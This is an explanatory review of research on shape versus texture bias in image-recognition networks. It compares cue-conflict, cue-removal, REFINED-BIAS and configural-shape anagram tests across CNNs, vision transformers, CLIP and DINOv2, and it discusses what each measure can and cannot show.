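The finished CLIP models differ in too many ways to isolate the influence of language, but an alternative is to follow a single model as it learns. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, tested saved copies of an openly available CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image network, from its random starting point to the end of 65 rounds of training. The model developed a strong texture bias early on, which then gradually declined as it became better at classifying images and less sensitive to noise.

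The model's agreement with people's ratings of image quality, however, peaked in the early rounds of training and then fell. The researchers measured this agreement by checking whether the distance between a clean image and a distorted one in the model's representation matched the ratings. Across training, the agreement rose and fell with texture bias, with a correlation of 0.85. As with ViT-22B, a model can become more humanlike in choosing shape over texture while becoming less humanlike in judging how much an image has changed.

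The study offered the model only two captions for each picture, one for the shape and one for the texture. Every answer had to match one of the cues, so the scores are not directly comparable with those from the 16-category test. The study also followed only one CLIP model, so it cannot show that captions caused the decline in texture bias. A transformer trained on class labels might go through the same stages.

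A more direct approach is to add language to a network without changing its training images. Gowda, Jain and colleagues did this in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026), using small datasets of labelled images without captions for individual images. They used a pretrained language model with frozen weights.

Their explicit method starts from a written description of each class. The language model turns the descriptions into vectors, and the similarity between two vectors measures how related the classes are. The image network learns to classify pictures as usual, but an extra loss term pushes the similarities between its own image vectors towards those between the descriptions. Pictures of classes with similar descriptions should therefore end up with similar vectors. The language model is not needed after training.

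The implicit method inserts a fixed block from the language model between the image network and the final classifier, instead of using descriptions. A trainable layer on each side of the block converts the vectors to the right length. The image network then has to learn features that are still useful after passing through the block.

The researchers tested shape bias with cue-conflict images they made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary networks relied mainly on texture, and both methods shifted them markedly towards shape. Networks using either method also lost less accuracy as the researchers replaced more of the original texture in another set of images. Accuracy on ordinary TinyImageNet images rose from 58.7% to 65.6% with the explicit method and to 60.0% with the implicit one.

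This is better evidence that language has an effect than a comparison between CLIP and an ImageNet classifier, because these networks learned from the same photographs. The case is stronger for the explicit method, which changes the training target but not the network that classifies the pictures. The implicit method adds a transformer block and uses a different optimisation algorithm, and either could have contributed to the shift. Even in the explicit method, the descriptions supply information about which classes are alike, and a table of similarities from another source might have worked as well. The result also comes from small networks and datasets, whereas the ResNet-50 version of CLIP was still as texture-biased as an ordinary classifier after training on 400 million captioned images.

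## Whether a high shape-bias score shows reliance on shape

Suppose a network can recognise zebras by either their stripes or their outline. It always classifies a bear with zebra stripes as a zebra, so a cue-conflict test scores it as completely texture-biased. Despite this strong preference for texture, the network hardly relies on it. If someone smooths away the stripes in ordinary photographs of zebras, the network still recognises the outline and loses almost no accuracy.

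### Preference, reliance and ability

Shape bias measures only a network's preference, meaning which cue decides its answer when two cues conflict. It does not measure the network's reliance on a cue, which is the accuracy it loses when that cue is missing from ordinary images, or its ability to use a cue, which is how well it recognises objects from that cue alone.

Because the shape-bias score is a ratio, it also hides differences in ability. Kim, Lee and colleagues give an example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, where a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score, 80%, as one with 80% and 20%. The score can even rise while a network gets worse. If the first network's shape answers fell to 6% and its texture answers to 0.5%, its score would rise to 92%. Doshi, Fel and colleagues raise the same objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences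 in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) and propose an absolute measure of shape recognition instead.

### Faults in the cue-conflict images

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) find three faults in the experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. First, style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture, so a network that answers "chair" for a boat repainted in the style of a chair picture may be responding to shape. Second, style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A CNN typically averages its final feature maps over the whole image, so a texture that fills the picture can affect the answer more than a shape that fills part of it. Third, the human participants answered by clicking icons that showed a silhouette of each category, which may have steered them towards shape, especially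 when they were unsure.

Two earlier studies support the point about backgrounds. In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), Tartaglini, Vong and Lake faded the background of the original images to white in steps, and the shape bias of every model they tested rose steadily. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that ResNet-50's preference for texture grows linearly with the strength of the background texture. So the size of the preference depends partly on how much of the picture the texture covers.

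There is less evidence about the icons. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut silhouettes out of texture photographs instead of using style transfer, and people still favoured shape. This makes it unlikely that style transfer alone produced the human preference, but it is not evidence about the icons. The researchers also found the silhouette images harder to interpret because they separate shape and texture less clearly.

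People often cannot tell what the texture is, which is a more serious problem for the human comparison. Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape category and the texture category of cue-conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Participants also agreed with each other more about shape. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some categories have no distinctive surface, since a patch of painted metal could belong to a car or a boat.

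People's shape bias of 96% therefore partly reflects a limited ability to identify textures, since they can't choose a texture category they don't recognize. This may also partly explain why people whom Geirhos and colleagues told to report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one kind of information in an ordinary photograph, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measure how much of the original accuracy a person or a network keeps. To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into a grid and shuffle the pieces. They suppress what they call global shape with a 3-by-3 grid, which breaks up the overall outline but leaves large parts whole. They suppress what they call local shape with a 6-by-6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide, so it also cuts through parts such as heads and wheels. To weaken texture, they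 use a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths surfaces while keeping most edges. To remove colour, they convert the photograph to greyscale.

The experiment used 20 people and 800 photographs from 16 categories. Each person saw any given photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, then clicked a written category name or a button marked "not clear". The written names avoid the problem with the icons. The table shows the share of original accuracy that people and some of the networks kept.

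| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ViT | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| DeiT, a ViT trained only on ImageNet | 94% | 73% | 93% | 97% |
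| CLIP with a ViT | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 loses a fifth of its accuracy when the filter weakens texture and almost three quarters when the fine grid disrupts local shape. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias.

The two losses are not directly comparable because the filter and the shuffle differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, the filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. The shape measure compares edges at the same position before and after the change, so it drops when a piece moves even if the contours inside the piece are intact. Without a common scale for the two changes, the experiment cannot show that ResNet-50 relies more on shape than on texture. It is better suited to comparing observers under the same change.

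Shuffling also creates straight lines where the pieces meet. To check whether the lines alone lowered scores, the researchers copied them onto unshuffled photographs. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with full shuffling. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, scored 0.91 and 0.35 in the same two tests. Disrupting shape therefore lowers both networks' scores, but a large part of ResNet-50's drop comes from lines that a person would ignore.

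The comparison between networks and people also depends on how answers are scored. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 0.5, while people just chose a category. When the researchers instead took the network's most probable category as its answer, the share of accuracy kept under local disruption rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50 and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2. Under this more lenient rule, ConvNeXtV2, a CNN trained without captions, comes within about one percentage point of people.

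A small loss under shuffling means that an observer can recognise objects without their intact shape. CLIP's 76% shows that it can name objects from scrambled pieces about as often as people can, but it does not show that CLIP depends on shape as people are thought to. Shape bias does not predict how well a model copes with shuffling. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, trained a ResNet-34 partly to imitate a network that had learned from event-camera data, which record changes in brightness and so emphasise edges. Its shape bias rose well above that of an ordinary ResNet-34, but its accuracy fell more steeply as the shuffled pieces got smaller. CLIP models with a transformer also have a higher shape bias than a standard ResNet, yet they cope with shuffling much better. Kihara and colleagues describe their cue-conflict result as a change of preference and treat the two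 kinds of test as complementary.

### Architecture or training

The two ResNet-50s in the table have the same architecture, so the difference between 28% and 62% must come from training. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the training photographs much more. Burgert and colleagues take this as evidence that heavy reliance on local shape is not built into CNNs. The ordinary ViT, at 64%, is close to the ResNet-50 with modern training, so attention does not seem to matter much here.

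Architecture may still play some part, because several other CNNs with elaborate training did poorly. One of them, EfficientNet, learned from 300 million images and kept only 24%, so large amounts of data are evidently not enough. Captions do not seem to be necessary, because DeiT learned from ImageNet's labels alone and came within three points of CLIP. This weakens Burgert and colleagues' suggestion that training with language makes CLIP more humanlike.

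One possible cause is CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another and mixes their labels. This trains a network on objects interrupted by straight edges, much like those in a shuffled image. According to the researchers' training details, all the CNNs that kept more than 60% used CutMix, while the EfficientNet and MobileNet models did not. ConvMixer used it and still kept only 44%, so CutMix cannot be the whole explanation. If it accounts for part of the gain, the modern ResNet-50 may have learned to recognize cut-up pictures rather than to use a wider range of cues.

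The training images also affect which cues a network needs. When the researchers trained ResNet-50s from scratch on satellite and aerial photographs, the networks lost much more accuracy without texture than those for everyday photographs did. Networks trained from scratch on medical images generally depended most on colour. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, and stains and skin tones can matter for a diagnosis. Within ImageNet, ResNet-50 relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the 1,000 classes, but it needed local shape unusually little for some, including zebras, corn, spiders' webs and stone walls.

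Burgert and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They state that no method removes one cue completely while leaving the others intact, that shuffling and filtering can have side effects, and that some networks may have trained on similarly altered images. They also note that brief displays and 16 categories may not reflect ordinary human vision, and that nobody has yet systematically separated the contributions of architecture and training. The set of photographs may also favour whatever cues a standard ResNet-50 uses, because the researchers mostly picked those that this network had classified with the most confidence.

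### Testing shape and texture separately

Kim and colleagues' benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, measures ability more directly by presenting shape and texture in separate images, so that neither cue can obscure the other. Ten of its categories have a distinctive shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. To make the shape images, a program cuts the object out of a photograph, blurs its surface and draws its contours as white lines on black. To make the texture images, it takes patches from inside the object, away from the edges, and rearranges them. Each category has 300 source photographs. People identified 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, so the difficulty people had with the original textures largely disappears.

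The score uses the network's full ranking of its classes. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$, and there are $N$ images, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A network that ranks the correct class first, second and tenth on three images has a sensitivity of (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or 0.53. Plain accuracy would be 0.33, because it counts only the image where the correct class ranks first. Kim and colleagues calculate shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity separately, so a network can score high or low on both.

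A network's full ranking of classes matters because cue-conflict studies usually limit its choice to a few categories. Across a range of ImageNet-trained CNNs, the top answer among all classes matched the shape of a cue-conflict image only 4% of the time and its texture 21% of the time. When the choice was restricted, these figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture. The usual test therefore often counts an answer as recognition even though it wasn't the network's top answer among all classes.

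The new measure changes the ranking of models considerably, as these versions of ResNet-50 illustrate:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Stylised and ordinary ImageNet | 37% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Modern recipe | 21% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Strongest adversarial training | 74% | 0.43 | 0.50 |

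Adversarial training more than triples ResNet-50's shape bias but makes it worse at recognising objects from their contours. The modern training recipe, which comes from the same source as the one Burgert and colleagues used, leaves shape bias almost unchanged but raises shape sensitivity by about half. Someone looking only at shape bias would conclude that adversarial training had made ResNet-50 rely on shape and that the modern recipe had done nothing. The standard ResNet-50 is about equally sensitive to shape and texture, which fits Burgert and colleagues' finding that it does not depend mainly on texture.

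Architectures also rank differently by shape bias than by shape sensitivity. CMT-B, which combines convolution with attention, has a shape bias of only 30% but a shape sensitivity of 0.89, the highest among the architectures compared.

Kim and colleagues tested large models from two families: three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, a set of vision transformers trained without labels or captions. On cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP models had no statistically significant bias toward shape or texture. On the new images, all the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 models were biased toward shape. In both families, the models that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture, so a large model's improvement can involve both cues.

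REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. Its white contours on black look very unlike photographs, so a low shape sensitivity may partly reflect unfamiliarity with line drawings. Unfamiliar images also made the early silhouette tests hard to interpret. The shapes and textures come from different categories, so a network may score higher on one only because it recognizes those objects better. When the researchers added categories without a distinctive shape or texture, training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape no longer produced a significant shape preference.

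The validation is also somewhat circular. Kim and colleagues judge a benchmark by whether its results match what they expect, which is a shift towards shape after some kinds of training and no shift after adversarial training. By this standard, REFINED-BIAS does better than the tests by Burgert and colleagues and by Tartaglini and colleagues. But the expectation about adversarial training is open to dispute, since adversarial training has repeatedly raised shape bias in cue-conflict tests.

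### The case that texture still dominates

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Kayyam (2026) rejects the conclusion that CNNs have no texture bias. Kayyam accepts that textured backgrounds distorted the original test, but objects that Burgert and colleagues' method leaves traces of the cues it is meant to remove. To avoid both problems, Kayyam uses simple 28-by-28-pixel images. In the training images, every square contains stripes and every circle contains dots, on a plain background. Size and position vary at random, so a network can solve the task perfectly using either shape or texture.

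Kayyam trained several small networks from scratch on 5,000 of these images, including a CNN, a ViT and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses neither convolution nor attention, and averaged the results over ten runs. All the networks were nearly perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, so that squares had dots and circles had stripes, accuracy collapsed because the answers followed the texture. The networks also did better on images with only texture than on those with only shape. Cue conflict and cue removal gave the same result, which also held for textured versions of two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

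This is good evidence that networks tend to learn texture when it is as informative as shape and easier to pick up. In these images, almost any small window inside the object shows whether it has stripes or dots, while only the edges distinguish a square from a circle. The paper's abstract, published as *Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, goes further and attributes the bias mainly to architecture. Kayyam argues that small filters favour local detail and that pooling, which merges neighbouring values, discards the spatial relations that make up a global shape.

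The experiment supports that explanation less well. The MLP has no small filters or pooling, yet it too did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so convolution cannot be the only cause. When Kayyam allowed only a few of the CNN's units to be active at a time, the network relied more on shape for the squares and circles but did not improve on the digits and clothing. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith had also reported in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) that CNNs trained on images with conflicting cues learn to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. CNNs could still strongly prefer texture after ordinary training, because that result concerns only what they can learn.

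Both sides agree that a standard CNN depends mostly on local information. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when each image was cut into nine pieces and the pieces were shuffled, so it hardly needed the overall outline. They describe the information in the pieces as local shape. Kayyam regards it as fragments, and argues in the abstract that earlier studies mistook sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether recognising an ear or a wheel rim, regardless of its place in the object, counts as using shape.

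The two papers also draw opposite conclusions from shuffled images. Burgert and colleagues consider CLIP humanlike because it keeps as much accuracy as people do. Kayyam considers vision transformers defective because they tolerate shuffling that makes a picture meaningless to people. Both can be right for different grids, since people still did well with 36 pieces but would presumably fail with very small ones. A fair comparison would need to test people and networks across the whole range of piece sizes.

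The remaining disagreement is about whether better training can fix the problem. The rise from 28% to 62% in ResNet-50 shows that training can greatly change how a fixed architecture behaves. Kayyam replies that such training changes the behaviour but not the mechanism, so the bias returns when the images change in new ways. This prediction is testable, but the experiment with squares and circles does not test it, because Kayyam deliberately left out the alterations that modern training uses.

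### What a rise from 22% to 87% can show

The standard ResNet-50 gave 180 shape answers and 628 texture answers on 1,200 images, which is a shape bias of 22%. A network could match ViT-22B's 87% by giving 1,044 shape answers and 156 texture answers. It could also match it with the same 180 shape answers as the ResNet-50 and only 27 texture answers. That network would have largely stopped responding to the textures without recognising any more shapes. ViT-22B's high accuracy on other altered images makes the second case unlikely, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

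The rise in shape bias is strong evidence of a change in preference, because ViT-22B reached 87% even though the textured backgrounds make a high score harder to reach. The comparison with the human score of 96% is less informative, because people often could not identify the textures and may have taken cues from the icons.

Neither Burgert and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues tested whether ViT-22B relies on shape in ordinary photographs. The model's preference for shape also doesn't establish how well it can use shape, since adversarial training raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 74% while its shape sensitivity fell. Even high shape sensitivity would only show that a model can use contours in the image. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their drawings may not fully capture three-dimensional form or changes of viewpoint, so a network could recognise every contour drawing in the benchmark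 and still be unable to tell a slanted round plate from an oval one.

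## Recognising objects from the arrangement of their parts

A program that detected only pointed ears would recognise many silhouettes of cats. It would be using shape, because a silhouette has no texture, but it would give the same answer if someone moved the ears to the cat's feet. Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, use cats' ears as an example of a local shape cue, which they contrast with global shape, the way an object's parts fit together. Global shape is also called configural shape.

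A network can match an outline piece by piece without representing where the pieces are. For example, it might have separate detectors for ears, paws and tails, and average each detector's responses over the whole image, as many CNNs do in their last step. These averages hardly change when the pieces move. If an image were cut into sixteen squares in a four-by-four grid, a network that only tallied the pieces would give the same label to all of their roughly 21 trillion arrangements. To distinguish the arrangements, it has to represent relations between pieces, such as an ear lying directly above an eye.

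In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Nicholas Baker and colleagues tested whether networks rely on local contours or overall shape. They altered silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. In one experiment they cut the silhouettes apart and rejoined the parts in a different order, which kept most of the local outline. In another they kept the arrangement but gave the outline a saw-tooth edge. People did poorly on the rearranged silhouettes and well on the jagged ones, while the networks did better on the rearranged ones. The teeth hid the original contours, but they are also an unusual local feature that may have misled the networks.

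### Silhouettes with one half flipped

In 2022, Baker and James Elder made a subtler change by cutting animal silhouettes in half, mirroring one half from left to right and rejoining them. The front of an animal might then face one way above legs that face the other. They called the results Frankensteins, which Elder describes in York University's *Study: Even smartest AI models don't match human visual processing* (2022) as having "all the right local features, but in the wrong places".

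People recognised the Frankensteins less often than the whole silhouettes, while the networks did equally well on both. Jarvers and Neumann report that this held for a standard CNN, a network with recurrent connections modelled on the brain, a ResNet trained on stylised images and vision transformers. When Baker and Elder turned the silhouettes upside down, people and networks both did worse. People's performance dropped less with Frankensteins than with whole silhouettes, which suggests that turning a whole animal over also disrupts their perception of how its parts are arranged. The networks showed no such difference.

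Flipping half of a silhouette is a weak test for some shapes. It leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged, as Doshi, Fel and colleagues point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The effect on people also varies among asymmetrical shapes. In *The Contribution of Configural Shape to Object Recognition*, Samet, Kahlon and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at whole and flipped silhouettes. A late response over the right temporal cortex differed between the two, but only for animals that flipping made much harder to recognise.

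Jarvers and Neumann raise a different problem, that the networks had learned from photographs and not silhouettes. A network might use both local and global shape in photographs, yet only its local features might still work on a black cut-out. Their own experiments compared photographs and silhouettes with degraded local or global shape, and found that plain feed-forward CNNs did not integrate shape globally. Networks with residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) or recurrent connections were weakly sensitive to global shape in their middle layers, but this sensitivity disappeared in later layers.

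Equal accuracy on whole and flipped silhouettes shows that the networks did not need the arrangement of parts, but not that they were unable to use it. For example, a network that can recognise zebras by either stripes or outline does not need the stripes, but it can still use them. Testing whether networks can use the arrangement requires pictures that are impossible to classify correctly without it.

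### Two animals from the same sixteen pieces

Doshi, Fel and colleagues made pairs of pictures that contain exactly the same pieces in different arrangements. In one pair, a picture of a wolf is divided into a four-by-four grid, and rearranging the 16 pieces produces an elephant. A tally of the pieces therefore cannot distinguish the wolf from the elephant.

The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A written prompt steers the process. Here the prompts asked for a painting of a given animal in black paint on a grey background. At each step, the model estimates the noise in the current picture as if it showed a wolf. A program then moves the pieces into their second order, and the model estimates the noise as if the rearranged picture showed an elephant. The program moves this second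 estimate back into the original order and combines the two:

$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon(z_t, \text{wolf}) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon(\Pi(z_t), \text{elephant})\big)$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise, $\Pi$ is the rearrangement of the 16 pieces and $\Pi^{-1}$ undoes it. Removing the combined noise makes the picture look more like a wolf with the pieces in one order and more like an elephant with them in the other. The process runs first at 64 by 64 pixels and then at 256 by 256.

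The researchers made 72 pairs of pictures using nine animals (bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf). Their Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs for which a network names both animals correctly. Random guessing would get both right in one of every 81 pairs, or 1.2% of the time. A network that ignored the arrangement would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair and score zero, even if it named half the pictures correctly.

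Requiring two correct answers also widens the differences between models. If a network's errors on the two pictures are independent, an accuracy of 49% on single pictures gives a score of 24%, while an accuracy of 88% gives about 78%.

People took the same test. They saw the 144 pictures in random order, each for 750 milliseconds followed by half a second of visual noise, and chose among nine icons. The best of the 86 pretrained models approached the human score. The researchers describe the human experiment as small and show its result only as a line on a chart, so the human score is a rough target.

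### Equal ImageNet accuracy, different scores

The most informative comparison is between two vision transformers of the same size, both with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. One was trained on class labels, and the other, a close relative of CLIP called SigLIP, was trained to match images with text. They are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP named both animals correctly in more than three times as many pairs.

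| Model | What it learned from | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs with both animals right | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 76.4% | 17 of 72 | 24% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 75.0% | 56 of 72 | 78% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Images alone | 84.1% | 44 of 72 | 61% |
| BagNet-33, a CNN limited to small windows | Class labels | 61.3% | 4 of 72 | 5.5% |

ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. DINOv2's result also shows that this ability does not require captions, since its main network learned without captions or labels. Only the final layer, which turned that network's output into class names, needed ImageNet's labels.

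A different way of marking positions helps too. The supervised ViT-B/16 adds a learned vector to each patch to mark its place in the image. Doshi, Fel and colleagues tested versions of the same architecture that use rotary position encoding instead, and these scored 49% to 53%, about twice as much. Rotary encoding turns a patch's query and key through an angle that depends on its position. For a query $q$ at position $a$ and a key $k$ at position $b$ along one axis, with $R_a$ as the rotation for position $a$, the match between them is

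$$(R_a q)^\top (R_b k) = q^\top R_{b-a}\, k$$

The result depends on the distance $b-a$, so the network can learn a relation such as "two patches to the left" once and use it anywhere in the picture. If the versions were otherwise trained the same way, changing the architecture accounts for about half the gap between the supervised ViT and SigLIP.

The training data account for an unknown part of the rest. SigLIP and DINOv2 were both trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and from different collections. *Revisiting model stitching in the foundation model era* lists the WebLI collection for SigLIP 2, the successor of SigLIP, and the LVD-142M collection for DINOv2. The comparison does not control for the number of images or their content. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs, whereas images from the web also include many paintings, cartoons and logos. The anagrams look like paintings.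 A text-to-image model also generated them, so a wolf in an anagram may look more like the wolves in captioned web images than those in ImageNet.

Doshi, Fel and colleagues reply that the painted style cannot explain the low scores, because even low-scoring models could classify single anagram pictures. This shows that the style does not make the models fail completely, but an unfamiliar style could still make the harder picture of a pair even harder to classify, which would be enough to lower the score.

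*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) gives separate evidence that the amount of training data matters. Its test uses outlines broken into fragments, which an observer has to join up to recognise the object. People were right half the time with only 35% of the fragments, while most models were barely above chance. Larger models and models with more training data did better, and GPT-4o was almost indistinguishable from people. Models with more data also gained more from short line segments than from dots, which give no direction.

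The anagram test paper attributes its results mainly to training objectives. DINOv2 is trained with two copies of a network, a student that receives small crops of an image and a teacher that receives large ones. The student has to match the teacher's output, so a crop showing only a paw has to produce much the same result as the whole animal. The paper suggests that matching a partial view of an image with a caption for the whole scene has a similar effect. Filling in missing patches, another common way of training without labels, was not enough by itself.

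However, they tested networks that were already trained, and did not train any with different objectives on the same images. Their 86 models include CNNs trained on very large datasets, but no vision transformer trained on billions of labelled images, as ViT-22B was. Testing such a model would help show whether SigLIP's advantage comes from text or from seeing more images.

### Higher shape bias with little gain in configural shape

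Stylised training, adversarial training and sparsity, which lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their values, all increased shape bias substantially. But they raised the Configural Shape Score on the anagrams only modestly or not at all. This suggests that shape bias does not measure sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

An earlier experiment with ordinary photographs had the same outcome. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024), in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's internal representation stayed the same when they shifted, rotated or resized a photograph, and subtracted how much it stayed the same when they shuffled the photograph's pieces. A perfect score on the resulting index is 1, which means that shifting, rotating or resizing the photograph never changes the representation and shuffling its pieces always does.

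| Training method | Change in shape bias | Change in configural-shape index |
|---|---|---|
| Stylised images (ResNet-50) | +0.600 | +0.008 |
| Adversarial training (ResNet-50) | +0.511 | +0.08 |
| Sparsity | +0.468 | −0.05 |

The index has its own bias, because it gives a network a higher score for ignoring rotation, even though people find upside-down silhouettes harder to recognise. But it does not depend on painted animals or a diffusion model, so its agreement with the anagram result is useful.

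Across all 86 models, the anagram score and shape bias have a correlation of 0.64, so either measure accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other (0.64 squared). This may be because larger and better-trained networks score higher on both.

The 0.64 does not refer to the usual shape-bias ratio, which can rise when a network merely stops responding to texture. Doshi, Fel and colleagues used a corrected version, with $n_s$ shape answers, $n_t$ texture answers and $N$ images in total:

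$$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}}\times\sqrt{\frac{n_s}{N}}$$

On 1,200 images, a network that gives 1,044 shape answers and 156 texture answers has an ordinary shape bias of 87% and a corrected score of 0.87. A network that gives 180 shape answers and 27 texture answers has the same shape bias, but its corrected score is only 0.36. The correlation is therefore with a measure that partly depends on how many shapes a network recognises.

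The anagram score also predicted how well the models coped with noise better than corrected shape bias did (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.62), as well as how much they relied on the object rather than the background (0.76 against 0.32). These correlations do not show that using configural shape causes robustness, since more training data could improve both.

### Blocking attention between distant patches

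A vision transformer can relate one part of an image to another only through attention, so blocking attention between some parts should show which connections matter. DINOv2 ViT-B/14 divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into 16 rows of 16 patches. Doshi, Fel and colleagues restricted attention in the trained network, one layer at a time.

In one condition, each patch could take information only from patches within one or two horizontal or vertical steps. In the other, it could take information only from patches farther away. The class token, which collects the information for the final answer, had no such restriction. The researchers then compared the class token with its normal value and recalculated the anagram score.

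Cutting the long-range links, so that patches attended only to nearby patches, changed the class token considerably and sharply lowered the score. The damage was greatest in the middle layers. Removing only the nearby links had little or no effect. Cutting the long-range links did less damage in the supervised ViT-B/16, which scores 24%. Earlier work had found that vision transformers have long-range links even in their first layers, and these results show that one network depends on them much more than another does.

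Each anagram piece is 64 pixels wide, or about four and a half DINOv2 patches. A patch that can use information only from patches within two steps therefore draws mostly on its own piece, and gets little or no information from beyond the neighbouring pieces. This restriction hurts the network's performance, as we would expect if it identifies the animal from how the pieces fit together.

The two conditions remove very different numbers of links, however. At most 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of any given patch, counting the patch itself, so the near-only condition removes at least 243 links for each patch and the far-only condition removes at most 13. Doshi, Fel and colleagues conclude that the long-range links are both necessary and sufficient for the score. Necessity is harder to establish than they suggest, because removing 95% of a layer's links might damage it regardless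 of which patches they connected. Removing the same number of links at random would be a useful control. The same restriction mattered much less early and late in the network, though, which counts against purely general damage.

A second analysis compared representations of the pictures at each layer, without blocking anything. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, which scores 78%, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar representations than two wolves made from different pieces. In later layers the two wolves were more similar, and in the last layers sharing pieces had no effect. In ResNet-50, which scores 17%, sharing pieces affected similarity more than showing the same animal did at every layer.

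A network might still solve an anagram without using the whole arrangement. Rearranging the pieces creates new contours where they meet, and one of these might reveal the animal. Doshi, Fel and colleagues tested this with BagNets, CNNs limited to windows of up to 9, 17 or 33 pixels. These windows can span the border between two pieces, but none of the BagNets got more than four of the 72 pairs right.

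This makes it unlikely that tiny details at the seams are enough. But a 33-pixel window is only about half as wide as a piece, so the control doesn't rule out larger clues. Two or three neighbouring pieces might form a trunk, and a network could recognise the elephant from that without using the position of the legs. It would still need to combine several pieces, which a tally can't do, but it wouldn't need the animal's overall shape.

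In a follow-up study of the mechanism, *When Models See Wholes*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2026) separated information about a patch's position from information about its content. In high-scoring models, the layout of positions stayed intact into the deeper layers, while each patch's content came to reflect its surroundings. Blocking those contextual influences in the middle layers made the anagram score collapse. This fits the position-encoding result, but it is not an independent replication, because the same laboratory used the same anagrams. The researchers had already repeated the original test with 1,440 pairs, and the models' scores correlated at 0.99 with their scores on the first 72. That shows the score is stable, though any quirk of the diffusion model would affect both sets.

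### From a flat arrangement to a solid object

The anagrams are good evidence that some networks combine information from separate parts of a picture, which earlier tests with silhouettes had failed to find. But a network can learn the flat arrangement of a painted cat, with ears above eyes and a body to one side, without representing how deep the head is or which parts of the body slope away from the viewer. So even a perfect Configural Shape Score would not show that a network could tell a slanted round plate from an oval one facing the viewer.

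Shading can help distinguish such cases, and people and networks seem to use it differently. For *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026) made 120,000 images of computer-modelled objects with substituted textures, seen from many directions. Some images had shading and the shadows an object casts on itself, while others had neither. People were much better than any of the networks at naming the objects by shape, but the gap narrowed when the images included shading and shadows.

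These cues helped people mainly when they saw an object from an unusual angle, but helped the networks most at the usual angles. Baker and colleagues argue that people use shading to infer an object's three-dimensional structure, whereas networks treat it as a surface pattern, much like texture. A simpler possible explanation for the networks' results is that most of their training photographs show objects from the usual angles, giving them far more examples of shading at those angles.

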